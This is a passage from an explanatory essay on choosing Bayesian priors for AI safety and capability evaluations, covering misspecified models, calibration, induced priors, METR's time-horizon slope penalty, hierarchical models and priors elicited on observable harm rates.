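where T(y) is a summary of the data, such as the number of harmful outputs, h(y) doesn't involve θ, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Write E\* for an average over the real process. The pseudo-true value maximises the average log probability, which is

E\*[log h(y)] + θ × E\*[T(y)] − A(θ)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to θ is zero, so E\*[T(y)] = A′(θ). In any exponential family, A′(θ) is the model's mean of T. So the best-fitting candidate is the one whose mean of T equals the real mean, no matter how wrong the rest of the model is. If T counts harmful outputs, the fitted proportion of harmful outputs converges to the real one.

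Suppose an evaluator collects five outputs from each prompt, and the five always agree. A binomial model that treats all the outputs as independent is wrong. It counts each prompt five times, so its credible interval is too narrow by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5). But its p still converges on the average harm rate across prompts, so a prior on p still describes something real. Frazier and colleagues use an unknown mean as their simple example of a quantity that people can have meaningful prior beliefs about without knowing the distribution of the data.

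This protection covers only the mean of T. In another invented case, a deployed model produces no harmful replies on nine days out of ten and 20 on the tenth. A fitted Poisson model gets the mean right, at two per day, but implies that only 13.5% of days pass without a harmful reply, when the real figure is 90%.

The slope isn't protected either. The evaluator could replace the straight line with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve and belongs to a two-parameter exponential family. With plenty of data, the fit would reproduce the average harm rate over the tested settings and the average alpha of the harmful outputs. Both averages describe the tested settings, which don't include the deployed model.

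### Physical constants and tuning knobs

Engineers and climate scientists have a similar problem with computer simulations, which contain numbers that nobody can set from theory alone. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) call adjusting these numbers to fit observations "calibration". Later work, including Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), separates *physical parameters*, which have a meaning in the real system, from *tuning parameters*, which people adjust only to improve the fit. The statistician Jonathan Rougier gives an example from ocean simulators. Molecular viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow, can be measured, whereas "eddy viscosity" is a parameter in the code. Such parameters often stand in for processes that the simulator can represent only coarsely.

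A physical parameter can have a true value even if the model containing it is wrong. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) illustrates this with a simple machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before friction and other losses, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses a growing share of the work as effort increases, so the fitted β is too low even with unlimited data. It is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 for efforts between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. With only 91 observations from the highest range, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, which puts the true value 17 standard deviations away.

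Like the slope b, the fitted β changes with the range of measurement. But β has a correct value because it is the steepness of the real curve at zero effort, and an engineer could get close to it by testing the machine at very low effort. Someone could also define "the slope at alpha = 1" as the steepness of the real curve there, which is −12 in the invented example. That would be a legitimate quantity, but neither fitted slope estimates it.

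Some parameters fall between these cases. O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The model assumes exponential cooling, but the real cooling is not exponential, so it is unclear what the model's cooling parameter corresponds to. O'Hagan has to choose a definition based on one point of the real curve, which gives 0.413. Fitting the model over three time ranges gives 0.159, 0.237 and 0.401. The object's highest temperature is 12.17 on the example's scale, regardless of how the cooling parameter is defined.

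In calibration, "the" value of a parameter can mean several things. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, distinguish the best-fitting value in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, the value that minimises the squared gap between simulation and reality over the range studied, and the real physical value. These can differ, and Li and Xiong warn that extrapolating from either of the first two may be unreliable. According to *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* (2021), the value that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates depends on the analyst's prior assumptions about the gap between simulation and reality.

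In a safety evaluation, the judge's detection rate s and false-alarm rate f are like physical parameters because, for a stated population of replies, reviewers could measure both without using the formula that contains them. The slope b is a tuning parameter. Earlier fits may give an evaluator useful information about it, but no instrument measures b itself.

### When is it reasonable to rely on the pseudo-true value?

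An evaluator could accept all this and still use the fitted line to predict the deployed rate, hoping the prediction is close enough. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) examines what a Bayesian would have to believe for this to be reasonable.

They assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the observable data perfectly, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the model being wrong. The quantities of interest, θ, have a definition that doesn't depend on the model. The model implies a set of linear equations, Y = Xθ, where Y and X come from the data and there are more equations than unknowns. If the model is wrong, the equations fail at the real θ, and the misses are

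η = Y − Xθ

In one of their examples, the researcher fits a logistic curve at some observed inputs and wants the log-odds of an outcome at two inputs not yet observed. The blended-model evaluation has the same structure. Let θ be the real log10 harm rates at alpha = 0 and alpha = 1, which are 0 and −6. A straight line between those two points has values of −1.8, −3.0 and −4.2 at alpha = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The measured values are −0.54, −1.50 and −2.94, so η is (1.26, 1.50, 1.26).

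The evaluator can't calculate these misses without already knowing the answer. The evaluator can see only the misses from the best-fitting line, which are −0.08, 0.16 and −0.08. Andrews and colleagues split the squared size of η into a detectable part, which shows up as misses from that line, and an undetectable part, which moving the line absorbs completely. Here the total is 5.43 and the detectable part is 0.04, less than 1%. The undetectable part causes the entire error in the predicted deployed rate.

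If η could be anything, every θ would be compatible with the data, so a Bayesian needs a prior on η as well as on θ. Andrews and colleagues study priors under which the weighted sum of squared misses, calculated for each θ, contains all the relevant information in the data. Assuming that the misses average zero under the prior and that their distribution doesn't depend on X, they prove that these are exactly the *rotation-invariant* priors, for which only the overall weighted size of the misses matters, not their pattern. With equal weights, for example, misses of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) must be as plausible as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

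Rotation invariance is a strong assumption for an extrapolation. An evaluator who suspects that the real relation bends smoothly would expect misses with the same sign, as in the invented curve, so their prior would not be rotation-invariant.

Within this class, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value if the prior makes the expected size of the misses vanishingly small and has thin tails. Thin tails, such as those of the normal distribution, mean that the probability of large misses falls off faster than any power of their size. Under such a prior, the posterior concentrates even if the data show that the model is badly wrong. A person with this prior must keep believing that the model is no more wrong than the data require.

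Small changes to the prior undo this result. Suppose an evaluator using the settings 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 has a flat prior on θ and believes the misses are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 95% credible interval for the log10 deployed rate is −4.66 ± 0.04, which is narrow and far from the real value of −6. Now suppose the evaluator gives that belief a probability of 99.9% and gives the other 0.1% to misses with a standard deviation of 1. The middle point lies 0.16 from the best line, which is almost impossible if the standard deviation is 0.01. Nearly all the probability therefore moves to the alternative, and the interval widens to −4.66 ± 3.6, which is a deployed rate between five in a billion and about one in ten.

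Andrews and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data show any misfit, mixing in any fixed prior that allows misses of every size stops the concentration, however small that prior's weight. In the limit, the posterior is the same as if the researcher had used the added prior alone. Heavy tails have a similar effect. If the prior on the misses is a t-distribution, which gives large misses more probability than a normal distribution does, the posterior keeps a spread proportional to the visible misfit, even as the expected size of the misses goes to zero.

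They also construct an interval that, for every prior in the class, contains the real value with the stated probability, averaged over that prior. It is centred on the pseudo-true value and widens as the visible misfit grows. For the three invented settings, the 95% interval is −4.66 ± 4.63, which runs from one in two billion to 93%. This contains the real rate but doesn't help decide whether to release the model. Two settings determine a line, which leaves only one to show how badly a line fits, so measuring at more settings could narrow the interval a lot.

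### If all models are wrong

Kelly and colleagues repeat the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful". If that is right, one could object that no parameter has a true value, and that a prior on the harm rate p is no more meaningful than a prior on the slope b.

The objection is correct if "true value" can only mean the value at which the whole model matches reality. But some parameters also have a definition outside the model. Andrews and colleagues study such quantities, including the average effect of a treatment, which is well defined even when the researcher's equations are wrong. If the developer updates the chatbot halfway through November, the binomial model is wrong because it assumes a single chance p. The share of November's replies that are harmful still exists, and a random sample from the whole month still estimates it. The slope b has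 no definition outside the model.

Sometimes a parameter has no true value, but talking as if it had one does hardly any harm. If the invented curve were −5.9 × alpha − 0.1 × alpha², the two evaluators would find slopes of −6.00 and −6.04, and the first would overestimate the deployed rate by only 5%. With realistic amounts of data, however, results from the tested settings may not distinguish this curve from one that bends much more.

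An evaluator can still give a prior on b a definite meaning by fixing the settings and the fitting method. For a least-squares line through alpha = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a slope of −6 means that the harm rate falls about 250-fold between 0.3 and 0.7. That is a claim about two real rates, which anyone with enough outputs can check. But the prior doesn't carry over to other settings. On the same curve, the rate falls about 2,300-fold between 0.5 and 0.9, so an evaluator who reused the prior there would start from the wrong slope.

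## What does a prior on the parameters do to the estimate?

Any prior on the parameters implies a distribution for the target quantity, called the *induced prior*, because the evaluator calculates the target from the parameters. An evaluator with no opinion about a slope may give it a wide prior to avoid committing to much, but that vague prior can induce a definite, and sometimes absurd, belief about the harm rate.

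### The deployed rate in the blended-model evaluation

N(m, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Suppose the evaluator gives the intercept a and the slope b independent priors, N(0, 1) for a and N(0, 25) for b. The slope then has a standard deviation of 5, so under this prior it is not unusual for the harm rate to rise or fall by a factor of 100,000 as the dial goes from 0 to 1.

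The log10 deployed rate is a + b. Since a and b are independent and normal, their sum is also normal and its variance is the sum of theirs, so the induced prior on a + b is N(0, 26). This prior is symmetric around zero, which corresponds to a harm rate of 100%. Half of the prior probability is therefore on deployed harm rates above 100%, and 42% is on rates above 1,000%.

The evaluator could throw out every pair (a, b) that gives an impossible deployed rate. The remaining pairs give a median deployed rate of 0.036%, a 16% chance of a rate above 10%, and a 24% chance of a rate below one in a million. The evaluator never chose these beliefs, though they might be sensible for some models.

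Good data can make up for a bad prior. In an invented test, the measured log10 rates at alpha = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are −1.8, −3.0 and −4.2, each with a standard error of 0.3. The points lie exactly on a line that reaches −6 at alpha = 1, which matches the real deployed rate of one in a million. The table shows the results for three priors on b, with the prior on a kept at N(0, 1) and the measurement errors treated as normal.

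| Prior on b | Prior chance of a deployed rate below one in a million | Estimated deployed rate (median) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 25) | 12% | 1.3 in a million | 0.13 to 12 in a million |
| N(0, 4) | 0.4% | 3.6 in a million | 0.43 to 30 in a million |
| N(0, 1) | 0.001% | 28 in a million | 4.8 to 160 in a million |

The widest prior distorts the estimate little, even though it implies impossible rates, because the data outweigh it. The narrower priors pull the slope towards zero, which flattens the line and raises its far end. Under N(0, 4), the fitted line stays within 0.23 of the measured heights, less than one standard error, so a plot of the fit would look fine even though the estimate is 3.6 times too high. Under N(0, 1), the credible interval excludes the real rate.

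### A wide prior on log-odds

Many evaluators use logistic regression, which can't produce a rate above 100%. It models the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the simplest version, the only parameter is an intercept equal to the log-odds. An evaluator who wants to be uncommitted might give this intercept the prior N(0, 100).

A harm rate of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, and a rate of 99% has log-odds of 4.6. A prior on the intercept with a standard deviation of 10 puts about 65% of its probability outside this range, and only 17% on harm rates between 10% and 90%. This prior amounts to a belief that the model is either almost always or almost never harmful, so a single output largely determines the estimate. After one harmless output, the predicted chance that the next one is harmful drops from 50% to about 8%, compared with 33% under a uniform prior on the rate itself.

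Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood*, discuss a similar case, a logistic regression in which the prior forces the standard deviation of the log-odds between groups above 3. The resulting rates cluster near 0% and 100%. They argue that such a distribution isn't really a prior, because the data it would generate look nothing like the data people usually analyse with logistic regression.

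### One prior for each prompt

A prior can also go wrong when every parameter is a real rate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, and the evaluator gives each prompt's harm rate an independent uniform prior from 0 to 100%. The average of these 100 rates then has a prior mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only 2.9 percentage points. Before any test, the evaluator is therefore 96% sure that the benchmark's average harm rate is between 44% and 56%. The prior probability that it is below 10% is about one in 10^58.

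Now suppose the evaluator collects one output per prompt and all 100 are harmless. Each prompt's posterior is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3, so the estimated average harm rate is 33%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 38%. If the evaluator had assumed one shared rate with a uniform prior, the same data would have given a Beta(1, 101) posterior, with a mean of about 1% and a 95% interval that ends at 3.6%. To bring the estimate down to 1% with separate priors, the evaluator would need 98 harmless outputs from every prompt, or 9,800 in total.

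The problem comes from the priors being independent. A harmless reply to one prompt then provides no information about any other, so the evaluator starts with the original prior for each of the 100 prompts. Something similar happens in an example from Gelman and colleagues, where independent N(0, 1) priors on many regression coefficients seem weak individually but together fix the overall size of the coefficients almost exactly.

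Published evaluations do use independent priors. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own Beta prior and collected 10 or 50 outputs per prompt. In one study, they compared two OpenAI models on 80 open-ended prompts from MT-Bench, with a Beta(1, 1) prior for each prompt on the chance that a judge would prefer the first model's answer. In the other, they measured how often GPT-4o mini refused 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on each refusal rate. They chose this U-shaped prior because they weakly expected the model to refuse any given prompt either nearly always or nearly never.

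They then combined the prompts by taking the mean rate, the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold, or the lowest rate. In the MT-Bench study, the choice of prior made almost no difference to the mean, whose 95% interval was 51% to 53%. With 50 outputs per prompt, a uniform prior moves each prompt's estimate only 4% of the way towards 50%.

A pull of that size matters much more if the real rate is near zero. Longjohn and colleagues reported the number of JailbreakBench prompts above a threshold and the lowest refusal rate, but not the mean. An evaluator who used their prior to calculate the mean would overestimate the non-refusal rate of a very safe model. If the model refused all 10 attempts at each of the 100 prompts, for a total of 1,000 refusals, the estimated non-refusal rate would still be 4.5%. With 50 attempts per prompt, it would be 1%.

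The other two summaries have induced priors too. Before any data, Beta(0.5, 0.5) implies that about 14 of the 100 prompts have a refusal rate above 95%. After ten refusals in ten attempts, a prompt has only a 69% chance of exceeding that threshold, so the expected count would be about 69 even if every prompt had this perfect record. After 50 refusals in 50 attempts, the chance is 98%. With 50 attempts per prompt, the team found a most probable count of 94, so the data had largely overcome the prior. For the lowest rate, the prior gives a 99.9% probability that the model refuses at least one harmful request less than 1% of the time. Longjohn and colleagues concluded that the model almost never refuses some of the prompts. Their data support this, since the model failed to refuse two of the requests even when they took only its most probable words. But the same prior would make an evaluator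 nearly sure of such a weakness in any model before testing it.

### METR's penalty on slopes

METR's time horizons provide a real case of a parameter prior that changed published figures. METR's curve for each AI, with the 50% horizon h and the steepness β as its parameters, gives the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

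Let L be the logarithm of the likelihood, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The natural procedure is to find the h and β that maximise L. Until 3 March 2026, as METR explains, its code instead maximised

C × L − β²

with C = 10. The extra term penalises steep slopes, a common technique called regularisation. METR now describes its use here as a mistake.

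This penalty is equivalent to a prior. Dividing the expression by C doesn't change where its maximum lies, so the code was maximising L − β²/C. The exponential of that is the likelihood times exp(−β²/C). A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v has a density proportional to exp(−β²/(2v)), which equals exp(−β²/C) when v = C/2. METR's estimates were therefore the peak of a posterior, with a flat prior on the horizon and a normal prior centred on zero for the slope. The strength of this prior depended on both C and the scale of the task weights in L. METR's code still includes the term, but with C = 100,000, which makes the prior practically flat.

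A normal prior centred on zero for the slope implies strange beliefs about real success rates. A slope of zero means the AI has a 50% chance on every task, whether the task takes a person one second or 20 hours. The prior also puts half of its probability on negative slopes, which would mean the AI does better on longer tasks.

The penalty made every curve shallower, but the effect on the 50% horizon depended on the AI. For any given slope, the best-fitting h makes the predicted average success rate equal to the observed one, so a shallower curve tilts around the middle of the AI's results. Suppose, for example, that a strong AI's fitted success rate on one-hour tasks stays at 80% when the slope changes. Its 50% horizon is 5.7 hours with β = 0.8 and 7.2 hours with β = 0.7, because a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If a weak AI's fitted success rate on one-hour tasks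 stays at 20%, the same change in slope shortens its 50% horizon from 10.6 minutes to 8.3.

METR found this pattern in its own estimates, where the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raise those of strong ones. It also generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. Since the early models are the weak ones, the penalty must also have slightly exaggerated the growth in 50% horizons over time.

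An error of 20% is small compared with the other uncertainty in these figures. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. But METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the same kind of curve, so an error built into every fit wouldn't widen them.

The slope strongly affects the horizon estimates even without a penalty. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the AI's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The drop in the 50% horizon comes from the choice of curve, not from a prior, and is separate from the dispute over typical and marginal 80% horizons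 in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

### The case for priors on parameters

METR's follow-up also provides some of the best evidence for parameter priors. After removing the pull towards zero, METR tried pulling each AI's slope towards the average for all the AIs. Predictions for unseen tasks kept getting better as the pull grew stronger, until every AI had the same slope.

METR then compared this shared-slope model with about a dozen alternatives by cross-validation. For each AI, it fitted the curve to all but one family of tasks, predicted the AI's success rates on the missing family, and repeated this for each of the roughly 80 families. The shared slope predicted best on both of METR's error measures. Apparently, one AI's results are too noisy to estimate a separate slope reliably. In Bayesian terms, the shared slope is a very strong prior that all the slopes are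 equal, with the common value left to the data. So the old penalty's fault was pulling the slopes towards the wrong value. A good parameter prior can also matter more than removing a bad one. METR's published adjustments for errors in task lengths imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12.

Parameter priors also keep estimates from becoming infinite. Suppose an AI completes every task of up to an hour and fails every longer one. The likelihood then keeps rising as the slope gets steeper, so the best-fitting slope is infinite and the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon. Any reasonable prior on the slope β prevents this. Such patterns are common in small tests, and priors become more necessary as the curve becomes more flexible. METR (2026) says it hasn't adopted a more flexible curve partly because it has too few tasks to fit more than a couple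 of extra parameters.

The broadest argument for parameter priors is that they let an evaluator share information across tasks or benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for *hierarchical* models, in which the parameters for individual tasks or benchmarks come from a common distribution, and the data determine its mean and spread. Each benchmark's estimate then moves towards its group's mean, and estimates for benchmarks with little data move furthest. Luettgau and colleagues say that this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per group, which matters because a single run of a complex task can cost hundreds of dollars.

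A hierarchical model solves the problem of the 100 prompts. It puts a uniform prior on the population's mean harm rate m and draws each prompt's rate from a Beta distribution with mean m. After one harmless output from each prompt, the posterior for m is Beta(1, 101), with a mean of about 1%, however much the rates vary between prompts. Each prompt still has its own rate, but a harmless output from one is now evidence about the others.

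Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with other methods, including one that resamples whole groups of tasks. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an AI moved a quarter as much as the resampling estimates. The paper encourages evaluators to adopt hierarchical models and provides its own in the HiBayES software, so an independent comparison would be useful. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek use a hierarchical model that separates an AI's ability from the difficulty of each task. On two benchmarks, the model fitted much better once they added a parameter for the extra variation between repeated runs.

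Priors in hierarchical models can also have surprising consequences. In the first example in *HiBayES*, the overall log-odds of a correct answer have the prior N(0, 1), which puts 95% of the probability on success rates between 12% and 88%. That seems fair for a typical benchmark, but if an evaluator used the same prior for a harm rate, it would give an overall rate below 1% a chance of about two in a million. Another prior in the example controls how far apart the coding and reasoning scores can be. It implies a 95% chance that they differ by less than about 8 percentage points, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated scores were 47% and 84%. With 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, the data easily overrode the prior. With 20 questions of each kind, they might not have. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting a model, which would reveal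 both problems.

The statistical theory behind that check comes partly from Gelman and colleagues, who argue that a prior can often be judged only together with the likelihood. Their main example is a survey of about 3,000 people in which the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among other children, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a uniform prior on the difference, the posterior probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. But known differences in the proportion of girls between human populations are mostly half a point or less. With a prior that reflects this (a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 points), the estimated difference is 0.007 points. The uniform prior would have been fine in a survey of the same size if real differences of 5 points or more were plausible.

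*Against Arianism 3* (2019), a blog post by one of the co-authors, announced a follow-up paper titled *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood in understanding the prior*. In the blended-model evaluation, the experiment includes the choice of settings. A prior of N(0, 4) on the slope does little harm if the evaluator can measure at alpha = 0.95, but much more if the nearest measurement is at 0.7.

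This is not an argument against putting a prior on the target quantity. Gelman and colleagues explicitly set aside analyses that start from a prior on an "externally defined quantity", and say such a prior can be clear before anyone considers the experiment. A deployed model's harm rate is such a quantity. In the survey example, the knowledge that rescued the analysis was also about something observable, a difference in births.

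### When the target is an extrapolation

Cross-validation doesn't show how well a model extrapolates. METR's test measured how well each model predicts tasks like those in METR's collection, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. A model with a shared slope could predict those tasks best and still be wrong about tasks that take a month. Likewise, an evaluator who leaves out one setting of alpha at a time can check predictions at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but not at 1.

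Parameter priors still stabilise the fit, but now they may also determine the answer. Fitting a straight line amounts to a prior that gives all its probability to zero curvature. In the invented test, a straight line with flat priors on a and b gives a 95% interval for the log10 deployed rate of −6 ± 1.1, or roughly 0.08 to 12 in a million. If the evaluator adds a curvature term, c × alpha², with a flat prior on c, the interval from the same data becomes −6 ± 4.2, or about 7 in 100 billion to 1.5%. Any prior on c between these extremes gives an interval between these two. The measured rates help very little in choosing a prior on c, because a straight line and many different curves fit them almost equally well.

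With 100 times as many outputs, the standard errors would be a tenth as large, and the interval with curvature would shrink to −6 ± 0.4. But this narrower interval is reliable only if the real relation has no further bends. If the evaluator adds a cubic term, the curve has four coefficients, and measurements at three settings can't determine them all. Part of the answer would then come from the prior, however many outputs the evaluator collects. Gelman and colleagues describe the same problem in models of random curves, where the data determine a combination of two parameters but not each one separately. They argue that a prior needs checking against the likelihood, and this check is therefore even more important for an extrapolation than for an ordinary fit.

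Sharing information still helps if it comes from models measured at the setting being predicted. Slopes from other models' blends between 0.3 and 0.7 are little evidence of what happens near alpha = 1. Models whose harm was common enough to measure at alpha = 1 as well would be much more useful, because the evaluator could see how far lines fitted at lower settings had missed. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement suggests that hierarchical models could one day use automated benchmarks to predict the results of studies with human participants. That would also need cases in which someone had measured both the benchmark and the human results.

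For a single new model with no such record, most of what the evaluator knows is about the deployed harm rate, and it comes from predecessors and similar products. They can draw a few thousand pairs of a and b from the prior, calculate the deployed rate for each pair, and check whether the results resemble what they believe. If half of the rates are above 100%, the priors on a and b need to change, and the obvious way to revise them is to start from the evaluator's beliefs about the deployed rate.

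## How is a prior on an observable turned into one the model can use?

Suppose that, before any test, the evaluator with the blended models believes the deployed model's harm rate is around one in 100,000, and is 95% sure it lies between about one in 9 million and one in 1,100. On the log10 scale this belief is N(−5, 1). The numbers are invented, but an evaluator could base such a belief on the record of earlier models or on experts' answers. The fitting software requires a prior on the intercept a and the slope b, so the evaluator has to convert the belief about the harm rate into a prior on a and b.

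### Making the target a parameter

The easiest translation is to rewrite the line:

log10(rate) = m + b × (alpha − 1)

At alpha = 1 the last term is zero, so m is the log10 of the deployed rate. The line is the same as before, with m = a + b, so its fit to any data is unchanged. But m is now a parameter, so we can put the belief N(−5, 1) directly on it.

The evaluator still needs a prior on the slope b and has to decide how b depends on m. The table uses the earlier invented test, in which measurements at alpha = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 pointed to the real deployed rate of one in a million. It keeps the N(−5, 1) prior on m and changes only the prior on b.

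| Prior on b | Estimated deployed rate (median) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), independent of m | 32 in a million | 5.9 to 170 in a million |
| N(0, 25), independent of m | 2.1 in a million | 0.25 to 19 in a million |
| Derived from a belief about the rate at alpha = 0.3 | 1.5 in a million | 0.17 to 12 in a million |

The first estimate is strange because, at 32 in a million, it is higher than both the evaluator's own guess of 10 in a million and the estimate of one in a million from the data alone. As before, a prior that pulls the slope towards zero raises the far end of the line. A careless prior on the slope can therefore distort the estimate even when the prior on the target is sensible.

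For the third row, the evaluator also states a belief about a second real rate, the harm rate at alpha = 0.3. They expect it to be about 3%, with a prior of N(−1.5, 0.25) on its log10, and treat it as independent of the deployed rate. If q is the log10 rate at 0.3, the slope b is (m − q)/0.7, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a prior for b directly. Under the resulting prior, b has a mean of −5 and a correlation of 0.89 with m, because a lower deployed rate means a steeper fall from 0.3 to 1.

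Parameters that are independent under a prior are generally no longer independent after a change of parameters. The earlier priors N(0, 1) on a and N(0, 25) on b were independent, but they imply a correlation of 0.98 between m and b.

Irons and Cinelli (2023), in *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments*, use the same approach for trials that compare the risk of a bad outcome with and without a treatment. Analysts often give the two risks independent Beta priors, which Irons and Cinelli find implausible for most trials. If about 1% of a population has an infectious disease, the rate among vaccinated people is probably 1% or lower. But under independent uniform priors, learning the first rate doesn't change the estimate of the second. Logistic regression links the two risks, but through odds ratios, which are notoriously hard to think about.

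They replace the risk with treatment, θ₁, by two quantities that doctors already discuss. The efficacy e is the chance that the treatment prevents a bad outcome that would otherwise have happened, and the side-effect risk k is the chance that it causes one that wouldn't have. With θ₀ for the risk without treatment,

θ₁ = (1 − e) × θ₀ + k × (1 − θ₀)

In AI evaluation, the treatment could be a safety update. If 1% of replies were harmful before the update (θ₀), and the update prevents 80% of those harms (e) but makes 0.1% of the harmless replies harmful (k), the new rate is 0.2% + 0.099%, or about 0.3%. Because the new rate is calculated from θ₀, independent Beta priors on θ₀, e and k make the old and new rates statistically dependent.

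Meaningful parameters still need sensible priors. For example, a uniform prior on k implies that updating a model with a 1% harm rate would produce a model with an expected harm rate of 50%. Also, no amount of testing can separate e from k without further assumptions, because tests measure only the rates θ₀ and θ₁.

### Imaginary outputs at several settings

Rewriting the line works because m is a simple function of a and b. In 1996 the statisticians Edward Bedrick, Ronald Christensen and Wesley Johnson proposed a more general method called *conditional means priors*. The evaluator states a prior for the harm rate at as many settings as the model has coefficients, then uses calculus to derive the prior on the coefficients.

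Take a logistic regression with two coefficients:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × alpha

The evaluator picks two settings, alpha₁ and alpha₂, and gives the harm rates there the independent priors Beta(u₁, v₁) and Beta(u₂, v₂). The joint density of the two rates is then proportional to

p₁^(u₁ − 1) × (1 − p₁)^(v₁ − 1) × p₂^(u₂ − 1) × (1 − p₂)^(v₂ − 1)

Each pair (a, b) corresponds to exactly one pair (p₁, p₂), so the density carries over to (a, b) after multiplication by the *Jacobian*. This is the factor by which the change of variables stretches or shrinks small areas. In a logistic regression, p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as a increases and at the rate alpha × p(1 − p) as b increases. The Jacobian is the determinant of these four rates of change:

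|alpha₂ − alpha₁| × p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)

Multiplying by it raises every exponent by one. The induced prior on (a, b) is therefore proportional to

p₁^u₁ × (1 − p₁)^v₁ × p₂^u₂ × (1 − p₂)^v₂

where p₁ and p₂ are now functions of a and b. This has exactly the form of a binomial likelihood for u₁ harmful and v₁ harmless outputs at the first setting, and u₂ harmful and v₂ harmless at the second. The prior is equivalent to a small imaginary test. For the straight line on the log10 scale, the same derivation gives one fewer harmless output at each setting, plus the condition that neither rate exceeds 100%.

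Suppose the evaluator chooses Beta(2, 38) at alpha = 0.3 and Beta(1, 99999) at alpha = 1, with means of 5% and 1 in 100,000. To use these priors, they add two rows to the data: 2 harmful outputs out of 40 at alpha = 0.3, and 1 out of 100,000 at alpha = 1. Ordinary logistic regression software then finds the peak of the posterior.

The 100,000 imaginary outputs don't necessarily outweigh a real test of a few thousand, because only one of them is harmful, and for rare events the harmful outputs carry nearly all the information about the logarithm of the rate. Beta(1, 99999) is therefore still wide, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 37 in a million.

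Statisticians had used imaginary data long before, under the name of data augmentation priors. If the evaluator starts from another prior, such as a normal distribution on a coefficient, imaginary data reproduce it only approximately. In *Data augmentation priors for Bayesian and semi-Bayes analyses*, Greenland and Christensen (2001) write that the accuracy of the standard formulas depends on two approximation steps, which they improve by adding offsets and scaling factors.

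The evaluator can check a conditional means prior at a setting they weren't asked about. The most probable curve under the two priors above passes through 5% at alpha = 0.3 and one in 100,000 at alpha = 1, so it predicts 0.45% at alpha = 0.5. If that seems far too high or too low, either one of the original guesses or the shape of the curve needs to change.

The weak point is again the assumption that the two rates are independent. With Beta(1, 19) at alpha = 0.3 and Beta(1, 99) at alpha = 0.5, the expected harm rates are 5% and 1%, but the second rate has a 16% chance of being higher than the first. Few evaluators would give that much probability to harm becoming more common as the blend moves towards the safer model. The evaluator could make such reversals less likely by choosing settings further apart, or could state a prior for one rate and another for the ratio between the two.

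*A hierarchical prior for generalized linear models* (2021) develops a related method that allows the predictions to be uncertain. It also produces a prior with correlated coefficients. For the normal linear model, the paper proves that the posterior means of the predictions lie between the estimates from the data alone and the evaluator's prior predictions. The earlier estimate of 32 in a million, which did not lie between the two, came from a slope prior that was not derived from predictions.

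### Why one output is not enough

Some experts have no opinion about rates but can forecast outcomes. In *predictive elicitation*, analysts ask these experts about observable quantities and derive the prior on the parameters from their answers.

The simplest question is how likely the next output is to be harmful. Suppose the expert says 1%. Under de Finetti's formula, this answer fixes only the mean of the prior on the rate p, so all three of these priors agree with it:

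| Prior on p | Chance that the next output is harmful | Chance of no harm in 100 outputs | Chance of harm in the next output after one harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(100, 9900) | 1% | 37% | 1.01% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 95% | 50.5% |

Someone with the first prior is nearly certain that the rate is 1%, so one harmful output hardly changes their estimate. Someone with the third thinks the model is probably harmless but may be terrible, so one harmful output almost convinces them that it is terrible. Asking an expert about a single output can't distinguish these priors, however carefully the expert answers.

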